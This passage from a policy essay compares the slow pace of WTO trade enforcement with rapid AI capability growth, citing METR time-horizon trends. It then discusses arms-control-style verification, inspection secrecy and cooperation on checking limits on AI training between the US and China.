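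China ended its export duties on nine raw materials about 42 months after the United States first complained. AI models improve quickly by comparison, as the title of a November METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, suggests. According to a February 2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the length of task that models could complete on METR's tests was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 3,250 times in 42 months. Models that could do one-hour tasks on the day of a complaint would, by the day of compliance, be able to do tasks that take a person about 3,250 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

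"Length" here means how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half its attempts. It doesn't measure danger or, as METR (2026) has stressed, how long a model can work unattended.

The comparison is only an illustration, because the trend may not hold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with several changes to the method. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time, though estimates for individual models were much less certain. If the doubling time were off by 10 percent either way, 42 months would contain between 10.6 and 13 doublings.

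The February post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Before 2024, the length of tasks was growing about threefold a year. At that pace, the one-hour task would become a 47-hour one in 42 months. A ruling as slow as the one on raw materials would, at either pace, concern a model its developer had probably replaced long before.

The rewritten clause applies before release and allows 30 days' notice plus ten days for answers. Those 40 days are about a third of a doubling. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control, argues that a system which detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". Daley wants checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that both sides have agreed in advance. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory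 Arms Control for the AI Age*, think governments write rules more slowly than laboratories can change global security.

### Where trade is a poor guide

Harm from a broken trade promise usually builds up gradually. A steelmaker, for example, loses orders over several years, and its government can respond with tariffs that roughly match the damage. If a company released a model that helped someone build a biological weapon, a tariff wouldn't remedy the harm, and the developer couldn't recall the model once others had copied it. Trade partners can let some breaches continue and sue later, but a government can't do that with a promise meant to prevent a single disaster.

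It would also be hard to set a penalty of the right size. WTO arbitrators can estimate lost exports in dollars, but nobody knows what dollar value to put on a skipped safety test. The United States could tighten its chip controls, but it has already done so for other reasons, so the threat would be weaker, as the threat of new tariffs was under Phase One.

Trade monitoring depends heavily on complaints from companies that are losing money. Few people lose money when a distant laboratory skips a safety test. An American developer that had to wait 30 days for its own tests might resent a Chinese competitor that didn't wait, but it would have no access to the competitor's data centre. The public is most at risk, and would probably learn of the breach only after something had gone wrong. The parties to an AI agreement would therefore have to pay for inspectors instead of relying on complaints.

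The secrets involved are also more sensitive than those in a WTO dispute. A carmaker that shows a WTO panel its contracts risks commercial harm. According to Daley, a single AI cluster may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies, so inspectors checking it could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support military work. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment to make inspections easier to accept. Separating the sites wouldn't help with the Shenzhen understanding, which concerns military systems themselves.

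### "It can't work" and "it reveals too much"

Politicians most often object that the other side would cheat. When asked whether the United States might pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in AI Frontiers, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Supporters of verification see this concern as a reason for their work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other.

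A more technical objection is that clusters are too easy to hide and software too easy to disguise. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, with substantial preparation, the difficulties would shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about data centres, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small and some of the same people worked on several of the papers. Miles Brundage co-wrote both 2025 surveys, and Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford survey and the draft agreement. All the optimistic estimates also assume that governments will make a serious effort, which none has yet done.

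Critics can also object that limits on computing are inadequate, because better methods let a small training run produce a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a fixed level of ability out of reach forever. They think verifiers could instead monitor the newest models, to give governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

Daley is more worried about intrusion. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismology couldn't determine how many were needed, and that year's treaty didn't ban underground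 tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Cryptography is usually proposed as a way for inspectors to confirm compliance without learning anything else, and it suits a single check. But Daley points out that a rival could combine many small results with satellite images, hiring records and power data, and analyse them later with better AI. It is still unproven that any system could prevent this when the rival is a state. Equipment that can also switch chips off would alarm the inspected side even more, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

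Rivals could test verification methods together before they agree on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found research on verification particularly suitable for cooperation, and Dong wants Chinese and American scientists to build the technical machinery without waiting for political trust. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but the work took two decades and had the support of existing arms control institutions. Daley wants an AI counterpart to work in short cycles, starting with parallel national or unofficial trials. In these trials, laboratories, chipmakers and government agencies would measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.
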